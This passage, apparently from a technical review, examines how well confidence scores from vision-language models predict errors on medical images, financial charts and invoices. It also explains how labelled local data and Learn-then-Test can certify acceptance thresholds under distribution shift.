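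The scores were more useful for predicting errors before the questions were edited. Fazla and colleagues took the answers that were correct on the original questions and checked whether the model's uncertainty on those questions predicted which answers would become wrong after the edit. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the chosen-option score predicted this with an AUROC of 0.80 when they added the "none" option and 0.65 when they removed the correct answer. For GPT-4.1-Mini, the figures were 0.77 and 0.63. They don't consider this reliable enough for individual answers. A hospital could still use the score to choose which kinds of question to test more thoroughly, since computing it requires only the original question.

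### Cutting a video from 18 frames to 6

A score can also barely change when the model is given less of the evidence it needs. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, first with up to 18 frames per video and then with 6. The model's median self-rated confidence was 0.9 both times, and the mean fell only from 0.832 to 0.804. In a separate run, the average probability of the chosen option rose slightly, from 0.870 to 0.876.

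Cutting the number of frames by two-thirds lowered the model's mean self-rated confidence by about 3 points and raised its error rate from 23.6% to 27.4%. Ortiz concludes from the small drop in confidence that the model's confidence doesn't reflect a lack of evidence. But calibration requires confidence to follow accuracy, not the number of frames, and the drop in confidence was close to the drop in accuracy. A fixed confidence cutoff of 0.71 also worked as intended. With fewer frames, it accepted 53.7% of the answers instead of 63.7%, and the error rate among accepted answers stayed at about 9%.

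Other results in the same study are more worrying. When the six frames all came from the first half of the video, accuracy in the run with option probabilities fell by 5 points, from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the average probability fell by only 1 point. And although the overall error rate stayed at 9%, it rose for descriptive questions, such as where something is. The cutoff accepted 81 of 100 answers to these questions with either number of frames, but the errors among them rose from about 6 to 11. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a cutoff can keep the average error rate steady while letting through more errors on one kind of question.

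### How a score can fail without a training set

A training-free score still depends on the vision-language model's own training distribution. Wang and Nalisnick (2025), in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, compared ordinary photographs with images of galaxies. They had each model describe the same image 20 times and measured how much the descriptions varied. When they added noise to the photographs, the descriptions varied more, and the models declined to classify more of the images if the prompt allowed it. The models were less accurate on galaxies that human volunteers had disagreed about more, but the variety of the descriptions and the confidence calculated from repeated answers stayed about the same. The models probably lacked the knowledge of galaxies needed to recognise which ones were ambiguous.

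Unfamiliar images can also make a model too cautious. Wang and Nalisnick mixed 1,000 heart traces with 500 images of random lines and told the models to answer "unknown" for anything that wasn't a heart trace. GPT-4o-mini rejected all 500 random images, but it also rejected nearly 900 genuine traces, giving it a precision of 0.36. Qwen2.5-72B rejected all the random images and about 750 genuine traces. The much smaller Qwen2-7B made almost no mistakes of either kind, so a model's size doesn't reliably predict how it will behave on this task.

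The threshold can fail even if the score still ranks answers well. Seifi and colleagues used up to 60 labelled answers from every benchmark to fit a conversion from each score to a probability. The resulting ECE was between 0.11 and 0.13, no better than assigning every answer the overall error rate. One likely reason is that the models' accuracy differed between benchmarks, so the same score corresponded to different probabilities. Their best method, which chooses a score based on the answer's length and also flags cases where the model declines to answer, reached an average AUROC of 0.79. It also needs these labels to set a separate threshold for each range of lengths.

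The case for training-free scores is therefore strongest when a user has no labels or can't see inside the model. If the bank's model is closed but returns token probabilities, the analyst can use them to decide which figures to check first, with little extra computation. But the bank can't assume that a cutoff of 0.8 will keep errors below 20%. It needs labelled answers from its own charts to test that.

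## From photographs to financial charts: is the estimator at fault, or the model?

If a confidence score does badly on the bank's charts, the bank can look for a better score or a better model. Khanmohammadi and colleagues' August 2026 finance study has the most detailed evidence on which would help more. They applied four kinds of probe, trained only on GQA's everyday photographs, unchanged to questions about financial charts, tables and documents. They compared these probes with three training-free scores: P(True), self-rated confidence and prompt ensembles. They used the same five vision-language models and judge as in VLCB.

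The probes are BICR, InternalInspector, SAPLMA and CCPS. The study omits P(I Know), the plain probe that most resembles BICR, so it can't show whether training with black images helps on charts.

The questions come from three benchmarks. FinMME has 11,099 multiple-choice or numerical questions about many kinds of financial figure. FinChart-Bench has 7,019 true/false, multiple-choice and open questions. According to *FinChart-Bench* (2025), these questions cover only about 1,200 charts, or roughly six per chart, so the results are less precise than they would be if each question had its own chart. MME-Finance has an English and a Chinese version, which the study treats as separate datasets. This gives four datasets and 20 combinations of model and dataset.

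For the English version of MME-Finance, the study's text mentions the 892 questions used in VLCB, but its tables list 1,171. The accuracies suggest that the study used the larger set. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 51.7% of VLCB's 892 questions correctly but 57.9% in the finance study, and the other four models also scored higher there. *MME-Finance* (Gan, Lu et al., 2024) divides the dataset into eleven tasks, and the 279 extra questions match five of these exactly. Most of the 279 ask for a description of the image. The finance results therefore cover a broader and somewhat easier set of questions than VLCB's.

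### Good ranking, poor calibration

Each cell in the table gives the AUROC followed by the ECE, both computed over the answers of all five models together.

| Estimator | FinMME | FinChart-Bench | MME-Finance, English | MME-Finance, Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P(True) | 0.658, 0.349 | 0.650, 0.285 | 0.737, 0.325 | 0.774, 0.353 |
| Self-rated confidence | 0.612, 0.501 | 0.576, 0.348 | 0.623, 0.491 | 0.604, 0.581 |
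| Prompt ensemble | 0.621, 0.421 | 0.695, 0.248 | 0.667, 0.373 | 0.663, 0.460 |
| SAPLMA | 0.635, 0.284 | 0.644, 0.119 | 0.602, 0.175 | 0.593, 0.297 |
| CCPS | 0.564, 0.346 | 0.578, 0.195 | 0.537, 0.306 | 0.473, 0.375 |
| InternalInspector | 0.616, 0.230 | 0.621, 0.043 | 0.589, 0.124 | 0.506, 0.180 |
| BICR | 0.685, 0.086 | 0.590, 0.149 | 0.619, 0.138 | 0.572, 0.137 |
| Base accuracy | 41.8% | 60.8% | 44.8% | 34.5% |

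A training-free score ranked answers best on three of the four datasets. Across the 20 combinations of model and dataset, P(True) had the highest AUROC eight times and BICR five times. SAPLMA, self-rated confidence and prompt ensembles each came first twice, and InternalInspector once. No method is a safe default for ranking, and training on photographs gave the probes no general advantage.

Calibration looks very different. The training-free scores had ECEs between 0.25 and 0.58, while BICR and InternalInspector stayed between 0.04 and 0.23. Khanmohammadi and colleagues conclude that trained probes are worthwhile because of their calibration. This holds for BICR, InternalInspector and SAPLMA, which each had a lower ECE than every training-free score on all four datasets. The fourth probe, CCPS, was about as badly calibrated as P(True) on FinMME and on the Chinese questions.

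Even the best two probes have a smaller advantage than it seems. Giving every answer a score of 0.5 would produce an ECE of 0.082 on FinMME, 0.108 on FinChart-Bench, 0.052 on the English questions and 0.155 on the Chinese ones. BICR had a lower ECE than this only on the Chinese questions, and InternalInspector only on FinChart-Bench.

The Brier scores show a similar pattern. An estimator that always gives a confidence of 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25. BICR beat that on FinMME, with 0.224, and InternalInspector beat it on FinChart-Bench, with 0.228. No estimator beat it on MME-Finance in either language. The probes' calibration may be partly a coincidence, because the weighting in their training suits a model that is right half the time, and these models' accuracy on financial questions is not far from half.

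Moderate scores still help a bank with a fixed cutoff of 0.8. BICR gave scores above 0.8 to between 2% and 12% of the wrong answers, depending on the dataset, while P(True) did so for 35% to 47%. The bank would file far fewer errors with BICR. But an estimator that always gave 0.5 would let no errors through, so the bank also needs to know how many correct answers pass the cutoff.

### Does confidence fail where the model fails?

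Training on photographs may have little to do with the probes' weak results on charts. Perhaps no confidence score can work well when the model is often wrong. In each of the 20 combinations, Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared the model's accuracy with the highest AUROC that any of the seven estimators reached. The two rose together, with a correlation of 0.68. Fazla and colleagues saw a similar pattern in medical images.

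Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human judgement, gives one reason to expect this. Servajean and Servajean (2026) use the theory in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*. Suppose a model must choose between two answers using noisy evidence. When the evidence is weak, the model makes more mistakes and also has less information for judging whether its answer is right. In the simplest version of the theory, a model that uses all its evidence would have an AUROC of 0.86 at 90% accuracy, 0.76 at 80% and 0.58 at 60%.

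Researchers tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three text tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative. They measured the strength of the evidence by $d'$, the distance between the two kinds of input in units of the noise. Across the nine combinations of model and task, the rank correlation between $d'$ and AUROC was 0.9.

To separate the quality of the confidence ratings from the difficulty of the task, they used the ratio

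$$M = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'},$$

where meta-$d'$ is the $d'$ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. A ratio of 1 means the ratings use all the evidence behind the answers. The models' ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, the AUROC differed significantly between tasks but the ratio didn't, so the tasks probably caused the difference. Mistral's ratio varied by up to 0.20, so accuracy doesn't explain everything.

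The theory applies best to true/false questions, where a guess is right half the time and looks the same whether it is right or wrong. Most estimators in the finance study had an AUROC near 0.50 on these questions. On an open question, such as one asking for a revenue figure, a blind guess is almost always wrong, so a good estimator could reach an AUROC close to 1 even for a weak model by recognising when the model is guessing. The best scores were about 0.80 on questions that only require reading text from the image.

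Evidence from stronger models also supports a link between capability and confidence quality. *Can You Trust the Confidence?* tested four closed and three open models on extracting information from documents. Confidence quality rose with every step up in capability within Anthropic's Claude family, but parameter count predicted it poorly across families. However, in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a small text-only test, gpt-4.1-mini was more accurate than gpt-4.1-nano (96.3% against 94.4%) but had a lower AUROC (0.79 against 0.87). Those figures are based on only four wrong answers from mini and six from nano.

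### What 20 points from five models can show

With a correlation of 0.68, accuracy accounts for a little under half of the variation in the best AUROC. If the 20 points were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.34 to 0.86. But they come from only five models and four datasets, two of which are versions of the same benchmark. If they carried only as much information as five independent points, the interval would run from about −0.5 to 0.98, and the correlation could easily be due to chance. The appropriate interval is probably wider than the first and narrower than the second.

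The correlation also can't separate low accuracy from other traits of weak models. LLaVA-NeXT-13B had the lowest accuracy on all four datasets and DeepSeek-VL2 the second lowest, so anything else these two have in common could be responsible, such as low image resolution. Khanmohammadi and colleagues list input sizes of 336 and 384 pixels for the two models' image encoders, the smallest among the five models, although both can also split an image into tiles. A model that can't make out the small print on a chart may misread the chart without any internal sign that something is missing.

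Most importantly, the vertical axis shows the best of seven estimators. A low value means that all seven failed, but another estimator might still succeed.

### English and Chinese

Khanmohammadi and colleagues treat the two versions of MME-Finance as a controlled comparison, with the same tasks at different levels of difficulty, but the control is loose. The versions share eleven types of task but have different numbers of questions for each. The English version has 229 questions about spatial relationships and 53 about investment advice, while the Chinese version has 166 and 91. It also isn't clear that the Chinese questions are inherently harder. When Gan and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL-72B, it scored 65.7% in English and 73.4% in Chinese, though a different model graded each version.

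The biggest change is in how well particular models handle Chinese. The table shows each model's accuracy and the share of answers that P(True) could accept at a 20% error tolerance.

| Model | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, Chinese | Accepted, English | Accepted, Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.9% | 56.8% | 52.8% | 43.7% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 52.3% | 53.3% | 42.3% | 34.9% |
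| Gemma-3-27B | 48.9% | 28.9% | 37.7% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 35.4% | 28.7% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 28.3% | 6.9% | 2.6% | 0.0% |

Gemma's results fit the view that the model is at fault, since its accuracy fell by 20 points and P(True) became useless for accepting answers. The results for Qwen and InternVL fit less well. Their accuracy hardly changed, yet the share of their answers that P(True) could accept fell by 7 to 9 points. Some of that drop may be noise, but P(True)'s AUROC also fell in four of the five models, including ones with stable accuracy, so the confidence score can get worse without a drop in accuracy.

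The combined results do not show this decline. Across all five models, P(True)'s AUROC rose from 0.737 in English to 0.774 in Chinese, because the gap between strong and weak models is much wider in Chinese. A score based only on the accuracy rank of the model that gave each answer would have an AUROC of about 0.62 on the English questions and 0.72 on the Chinese ones. Apart from P(True), no estimator in the study reached 0.72 on the Chinese questions. The combined AUROCs are therefore a poor guide for a bank that uses a single model.

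### A better estimator for the same model

Changing only the confidence score, while keeping the model and its answers the same, is a direct way to test whether the estimator is at fault. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, did this at the Singaporean bank OCBC. They had Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite extract fields such as dates and amounts from real invoices, synthetic invoices and advertising order forms.

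Their estimator uses 34 features of each extracted value. Some indicate whether the text is legible and whether separate text-recognition software reads it the same way. Others compare the value's position on the page with its position in similar documents, or check whether the net amount and tax add up to the total. A decision-tree model trained on documents of the same kind combines the features into one score.

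| Documents | Model | AUROC, self-rated confidence | AUROC, combined features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real invoices | Qwen | 0.736 | 0.911 |
| Real invoices | Gemini | 0.702 | 0.908 |
| Synthetic invoices | Qwen | 0.614 | 0.990 |
| Synthetic invoices | Gemini | 0.597 | 0.996 |
| Order forms | Qwen | 0.597 | 0.921 |
| Order forms | Gemini | 0.550 | 0.934 |

On these documents, the model's weaknesses clearly weren't what limited the quality of its confidence score. But a better probe might not achieve the same result, because Jin and colleagues used information that the model's hidden states may not contain, and they trained on the same kind of document they tested on. Invoices also suit this approach unusually well, since a total has a usual place on the page and has to match the other amounts. A question about the trend in a share price offers fewer such checks.

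*Beyond Logprobs* (2026) attributes the fault to the document rather than the model or the estimator, because a capable model that reads an illegible page will confidently transcribe noise. The idea is plausible and fits the legibility features at OCBC. But the paper's main result can't be right as stated. It reports 99.1% accuracy on the 80% of answers accepted, when accuracy on all answers was 73.3%. Even a perfect ranking would reach only 73.3/80, or 91.6%.

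### How much work the scores could save

For a bank, the most useful measure in the finance study is safe yield, the largest coverage the bank could reach within its error tolerance. The table shows the yields on FinChart-Bench at a 20% tolerance. The third column gives the yield of a perfect ranking, which depends only on the model's accuracy.

| Model | Base accuracy | Perfect ranking | P(True) | InternalInspector | BICR |
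| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 76.5% | 95.6% | 72.0% | 94.4% | 58.1% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 74.2% | 92.8% | 72.7% | 18.1% | 16.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 71.5% | 89.4% | 59.8% | 65.5% | 69.5% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 44.9% | 56.1% | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 37.6% | 47.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.5% |
| All five, one threshold | 60.8% | 76.0% | 38.7% | 1.0% | 4.4% |

InternalInspector could clear 94.4% of Qwen's answers but only 18.1% of InternVL's, although the two models are almost equally accurate. P(True) did about equally well on both, so the fault here lies with InternalInspector. For the two weakest models, no score came near what a perfect ranking would allow. Either these models' internals hold little information about which answers are right, or none of the estimators captures it.

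The 94.4% yield was also fairly easy to reach. Accepting all of Qwen's answers would give an error rate of 23.5%, so InternalInspector had to remove only a few of the worst ones. At a 5% tolerance, its yield on Qwen fell to 49.6%, still far ahead of BICR's 20.9% and P(True)'s 1.9%.

A poorly calibrated score can still have a high yield, because the threshold can be placed anywhere. With a separate threshold for each model and a 20% tolerance, P(True) had the highest average yield of these three scores on every dataset except FinMME. On the English questions, it averaged 28%, compared with 9% for InternalInspector and 6% for BICR. A bank that can tune its threshold might therefore prefer P(True), despite its ECE of 0.325 on those questions.

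The last row of the table gives the yield when all five models share a threshold. InternalInspector's yield falls to 1.0%, compared with 35.8% on the same answers when each model has its own threshold. P(True) falls only from 41.2% to 38.7%. InternalInspector uses a separate probe for each model, and a score of 0.7 from one probe can mean something quite different from 0.7 from another. This matters to a bank that switches models and keeps its old threshold, but not to a bank that uses one model.

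The simplest alternative is the model's own answer probability, which requires nothing extra. With one threshold for all five models and a 20% tolerance, it cleared 39.2% of FinChart-Bench, and no estimator cleared more. The estimators added more on the harder datasets. BICR cleared 9.0% of FinMME, 8.7 percentage points more than the answer probability, and P(True) cleared 21.1% of the English questions, 17.2 points more.

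With a shared threshold and a 5% error tolerance, the yield was near zero on all four datasets. Grading errors may be part of the reason. In a check of 100 finance answers, a human agreed with the judge 94.8% of the time, so disagreements were about as common as the errors the tolerance allows. If the judge marked one in twenty correct answers wrong, even a set of accepted answers that were all correct would only just meet the tolerance.

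All of these yields are also optimistic, because Khanmohammadi and colleagues chose every threshold using the test answers. The same thresholds may not keep errors within the tolerance on new answers. On the English questions, for example, InternalInspector's yield for Qwen at a 5% tolerance was 4.0%, or about 47 answers with at most two errors. Even if the threshold had been fixed in advance, two errors in 47 would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 13%.

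## The view that only labels from the new domain give a guarantee

A bank has to set its threshold before anyone knows which of next quarter's answers are right. Researchers who work on statistical risk control hold that the bank cannot choose that threshold from results in another domain alone. In their view, it can bound its error rate only by labelling some of its own answers, or by making assumptions about how its charts differ from data that someone has already labelled.

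### Two hospitals with identical X-rays

Suppose two hospitals use the same model to read chest X-rays that show a certain kind of shadow. The model answers "tuberculosis" with a confidence of about 0.9. At the first hospital, where tuberculosis is common, 95% of patients with such a shadow have it. At the second, only 40% do, and most of the others have scars from old infections. The X-rays look the same at both hospitals, so the model's hidden states, answers and scores have the same distribution.

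A threshold of 0.8 accepts all of these answers, but 5% of them are wrong at the first hospital and 60% are wrong at the second. More unlabelled X-rays would not reveal the difference. Good results on photographs, charts or a third hospital's X-rays would not reveal it either, because those results are the same whichever hospital uses the model.

Without labels from the hospital itself, a procedure for checking whether a threshold keeps errors below 20% receives statistically identical inputs at the two hospitals, so it approves the threshold equally often at both. If it may wrongly approve the threshold at the second hospital at most 5% of the time, it can approve it at most 5% of the time at the first, where the threshold is safe. A procedure without local labels must therefore almost always withhold approval or risk giving false guarantees.

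In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that labelled data from the old domain and unlabelled data from the new one determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new one only if the user's assumptions leave a single possible relation between inputs and labels in the new domain.

Even knowing that the shift is one of the two simpler kinds, covariate shift or label shift, isn't enough without knowing which. Suppose half the answers in the old domain have a high score and half a low one, and that 80% of the high-scoring answers and 20% of the low-scoring ones are correct. In the new domain, only 35% of the answers have a high score. Both assumptions in the table fit this observation exactly.

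| Assumption | Accuracy on all new answers | Error rate among high-scoring answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each score keeps its old chance of being correct (covariate shift) | 41% | 20% |
| Correct and wrong answers keep their old score distributions (label shift) | 25% | 43% |

A user who tolerates a 20% error rate could accept the high-scoring answers in the first case but not in the second, and would need labels to tell which case applies.

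Estimates made without labels can still be useful, and Garg and colleagues propose one themselves. They choose a threshold so that the share of old answers scoring below it equals the old error rate. The share of new answers scoring below the same threshold is their estimate of the new error rate. In their tests on many image and text classification datasets, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. But it would give both hospitals the same estimate, which would be off by at least 27 percentage points at one of them.

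### Exchangeability, and what corrections for a known shift assume

Labels from the new domain help because they can be exchangeable with the answers that come later. Let $Z_i$ stand for a question together with the model's answer, its score and whether it is correct. The observations are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged:

$$(Z_1, \dots, Z_{n+1}) \overset{d}{=} (Z_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, Z_{\sigma(n+1)}) \quad \text{for every permutation } \sigma.$$

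If a bank shuffles a year's charts and labels the first 500, those 500 are exchangeable with the rest. But if it labels only January's charts, they may not be exchangeable with the June charts on which it uses the threshold.

Statisticians can relax this condition when they know how the data have changed. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each labelled example a weight

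$$w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)},$$

where $p(x)$ is how common inputs like $x$ are in the labelled data and $q(x)$ is how common they are in the new data. They tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, using intervals designed to contain 90% of the true values. When they changed the mix of test cases, the intervals contained only 82.2%. With the correct weights, they contained 90.8%.

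The researchers knew the correct weights because they had created the shift. A bank or hospital would have to estimate them and assume that the relation between inputs and correctness stays the same. That assumption is false for the two hospitals, where every weight would be 1 and the correction would do nothing. The labelled data must also include every kind of input that occurs in the new data, so labelled photographs probably wouldn't work for financial charts.

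Uneven weights also waste labels. A common rule of thumb for the number of equally weighted examples that a weighted sample is worth is

$$\hat{n} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

If 50 of a hospital's 1,000 labelled answers have a weight of 10 and the other 950 have a weight of 0.5, the weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 180 equally weighted answers.

The same approach works for label shift if the weights depend on the labels instead of the inputs, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried it on a text classifier that sorts users' requests by intent, aiming for 90% of accepted answers to be correct. When 30% of the requests fitted none of the categories, only 75.3% of accepted answers were correct with the old threshold. Exact weights raised this to 93.5%, but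 the system then accepted only 45.5% of requests.

Estimating the weights can be the hardest part. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, studied systems that must keep errors below a limit and also answer a minimum share of questions. They prove that if a user knows only an upper limit on the weights, no procedure can reliably certify that a system meets both requirements over all such shifts, however much data the procedure uses. In 1,024 synthetic tests, their method issued 583 certificates with exact weights but only 8 with estimated weights, and none were false. When they applied the method to a real shift, from SQuAD to questions about news articles, it issued no certificates.

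### How Learn-then-Test chooses a threshold

A user with labels from the new domain doesn't need to model the shift. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a general way to turn such labels into a guarantee, which can be applied to a confidence threshold.

1. The user sets an error tolerance $r$ and lists $N$ candidate thresholds before looking at the labels, for example 100 values between 0 and 1.
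2. For each candidate, the user counts the labelled answers that it accepts, $n$, and the errors among them, $k$. These give an upper confidence bound $U$, the highest error rate that is still compatible with so few errors. The exact binomial bound is the value of $U$ for which

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} U^i (1-U)^{n-i} = \delta'.$$

3. The user corrects for testing many candidates. Each test can wrongly pass an unsafe threshold with a probability of up to $\delta'$. To keep the total chance of a mistake below $\delta = 5\%$, the user sets $\delta' = \delta/N$, which is 0.0005 for 100 candidates. This is the Bonferroni correction.
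4. Among the candidates with $U \leq r$, the user picks the most permissive, meaning the one that accepts the most answers. If no candidate passes, the system accepts nothing.

The chosen threshold $\hat{\tau}$ then satisfies

$$P\bigl(\mathrm{risk}(\hat{\tau}) \leq r\bigr) \geq 1 - \delta.$$

The probability refers to the random choice of which answers to label. If many hospitals followed the procedure, each with its own random sample, at most about one in twenty would get a threshold whose true error rate exceeds the tolerance.

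The guarantee holds however bad the score is, but a bad score reduces coverage. If the score is unrelated to correctness, usually no threshold will pass unless the model is accurate enough for the hospital to accept everything.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a less conservative alternative to the Bonferroni correction. The user tests the candidate thresholds in a fixed order, usually from strictest to most permissive, each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. Testing may stop too early, because the strictest thresholds accept few answers and can fail for lack of data.

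### How many labels a certificate needs

The calculation is simplest when a threshold accepts $n$ labelled answers and all of them are correct. The bound is then low enough if

$$(1-r)^n \leq \frac{\delta}{N}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n \geq \frac{\ln(\delta/N)}{\ln(1-r)}.$$

The table gives the smallest such $n$ at 95% confidence.

| Error tolerance | Error-free answers needed, 100 candidates | Error-free answers needed, one candidate |
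| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 35 | 14 |
| 10% | 73 | 29 |
| 5% | 149 | 59 |
| 1% | 757 | 299 |

These numbers count only accepted answers, so the user has to label more questions than that. If a threshold accepts one answer in ten, certifying it takes about 350 labelled questions at a 20% tolerance and about 1,490 at 5%. With 100 candidate thresholds, a single error among the accepted answers raises the number needed from 35 to 46 at a 20% tolerance, and from 149 to 196 at 5%.

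Priye and colleagues calculated how many accepted answers a user needs when some of them are wrong, as is nearly always the case. With a tolerance of 10% and a true error rate of 5%, a user needs 179 accepted answers to have an 80% chance of certifying a single threshold. A bank that wanted a separate guarantee for each of 50 types of chart would need 450 for every type, or 13,407 for every type if the true error rate were 9%. The number needed therefore rises moderately when many guarantees are tested at once, but very steeply when the true error rate is close to the tolerance.

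One shortcut is to skip the bound and use the most permissive threshold that kept errors below the tolerance in the labelled sample. That threshold often passes partly by luck, so its true error rate is about as likely to be above the tolerance as below it. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* compared this shortcut with Learn-then-Test on models that choose between options described in text. In 190 evaluations on data like the labelled sample, the shortcut failed to control errors as promised in 147, and Learn-then-Test in none. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) attributes the harm to users reading the chosen tolerance as a guarantee.

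### Certificates for medical images

*Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) applied Learn-then-Test to the five vision-language models from VLCB on three medical datasets. SLAKE has 2,094 questions in English and Chinese about CT, MRI and X-ray images, and the models answered 60.9% of them correctly on average. GMAI-MMBench has 21,748 multiple-choice questions (47.2% correct), and PathVQA has 6,111 questions about pathology images (39.5% correct). Half of each dataset stood in for the hospital's own labelled questions, and the other half was the test set.

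Four of the nine estimators are probes trained on GQA's everyday photographs, and three are scores computed by querying the model again. The other two, the average log-probability and average entropy of the answer's tokens, need no extra computation. The table shows each estimator's results without any medical training, with all five models' answers pooled. Certified coverage is the share of test answers that a certified threshold accepts, here at a 20% tolerance, and is zero if no threshold passes.

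| Estimator | SLAKE, AUROC | SLAKE, ECE | SLAKE, certified | GMAI-MMBench, AUROC | GMAI-MMBench, certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token log-probability | 0.659 | not a probability | 11.5% | 0.626 | 7.1% |
| Token entropy | 0.658 | not a probability | 11.5% | 0.625 | 7.1% |
| P(True) | 0.646 | 0.240 | 9.9% | 0.617 | 0% |
| Self-rated confidence | 0.632 | 0.301 | 0% | 0.557 | 0% |
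| Prompt ensemble | 0.634 | 0.150 | 3.6% | 0.608 | 0% |
| SAPLMA | 0.628 | 0.129 | 0% | 0.580 | 0% |
| InternalInspector | 0.681 | 0.031 | 7.6% | 0.603 | 0% |
| CCPS | 0.543 | 0.177 | 0% | 0.523 | 0% |
| BICR | 0.695 | 0.203 | 6.0% | 0.627 | 2.1% |

On PathVQA, no estimator certified anything.

A hospital would normally use only one model, and the results for single models are much better. On SLAKE, the best score certified 47.8% of answers for InternVL3.5-14B, 50.7% for Gemma-3-27B and 54.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B. These percentages are for the best of four scores, so a hospital would have to choose its score in advance or correct for testing all four. None of the four certified any answers for LLaVA-NeXT-13B, which answers fewer than half of the questions correctly.

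A fixed threshold of 0.8, which needs no labels, was unreliable. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried it with BICR and InternalInspector on every model and dataset. In 12 of the 28 cases where it accepted any answers, the error rate exceeded 20%. Where the error rate was acceptable, the threshold could reject far more answers than necessary. With BICR on SLAKE, it accepted 15.4% of Qwen's answers with an error rate of 2.5%, while a certified threshold accepted 53.8%.

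Across all models, datasets and sample sizes, 1 of 210 certified single-model thresholds exceeded the 20% error tolerance on the test set, with an error rate of 20.3%. The shortcut without a bound exceeded it in 409 of 778 cases. All of these error rates depend on grading by a language model, which was slightly stricter than a human annotator, so the true coverage could be somewhat higher.

### A threshold doesn't need a calibrated score

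A user who sets the threshold with local labels doesn't need a calibrated score, because Learn-then-Test uses only how the score ranks the answers. The two token scores aren't probabilities, yet they certified the most answers on both SLAKE and GMAI-MMBench. InternalInspector certified fewer on SLAKE, despite its low ECE of 0.031.

AUROC doesn't predict certified coverage well either. On GMAI-MMBench, BICR and token entropy have almost the same AUROC, but token entropy certifies more than three times as many answers. This can happen because AUROC measures the whole ranking, while certification depends on the number of errors among the highest-ranked answers.

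The token scores' lead is less general than the conclusion about calibration. Of the four scores tested, InternalInspector did best on Qwen and Gemma, and P(True) did best on InternVL.

### Retraining the probe or setting the threshold

A hospital with labelled answers can use all of them to certify a threshold for an existing score, or use some to retrain a probe on medical images and the rest to certify the new probe's threshold. Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared the two options with the same number of labels. For the second, they trained a new BICR or InternalInspector probe on half of the labels, keeping the settings they had chosen on GQA.

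The table shows BICR's certified coverage on SLAKE at a 20% tolerance. Each figure is an average over five random samples of labelled questions, with a sample counted as zero if nothing passed.

| Model | 500 labels, threshold only | 500 labels, retrained | 1,000 labels, threshold only | 1,000 labels, retrained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 5.7% | 43.0% | 30.5% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 48.7% | 5.1% | 54.1% | 64.9% |
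| Gemma-3-27B | 15.0% | 18.9% | 38.2% | 52.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 0.0% | 4.2% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All five, one threshold | 0.0% | 9.8% | 6.8% | 37.6% |

With 1,000 labels, retraining the probe was better for every model that could certify anything. With 500, it was much worse for Qwen, because the transferred probe already ranked Qwen's answers well and retraining left only 250 labels for the certificate. For Gemma, retraining InternalInspector with 1,000 labels reduced the certified share from 49.6% to 35.8%.

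These results also show that a good out-of-domain score can reduce the number of local labels needed for a guarantee, although it can't provide the guarantee itself. Qwen's transferred BICR probe certified nearly as much with 500 labels as with 1,000.

The hospital can try both options on the same labels and use whichever certifies more, but it then has to correct for 200 candidates instead of 100. This raises the number of error-free answers needed at a 20% tolerance only from 35 to 38.

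Retraining needed more labels on the harder datasets. With 2,500 labels on PathVQA and one threshold for all five models, the retrained BICR certified 11.4%, while no existing score certified anything. On GMAI-MMBench, it certified 9.3% and token entropy certified 5.0%. The retrained BICR seems to have learned more than which kinds of question the models get wrong, since a classifier given only the question text certified 13.3% on SLAKE but nothing on PathVQA or GMAI-MMBench.

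When labels are scarce, using a smaller share of them for training helps. With 500 labels on SLAKE and one threshold for all five models, using a quarter of the labels for training certified 14.5%, compared with 9.8% for an even split. With 1,000 labels, the even split was best.

A hospital would probably want far fewer than 20% errors, but only a few single models could certify any answers at a 10% tolerance. The best averages were 21.6% of SLAKE answers for Qwen without retraining and 26.9% for InternVL with retraining. At a 5% tolerance, none of the 462 combinations the researchers tried certified any answers.

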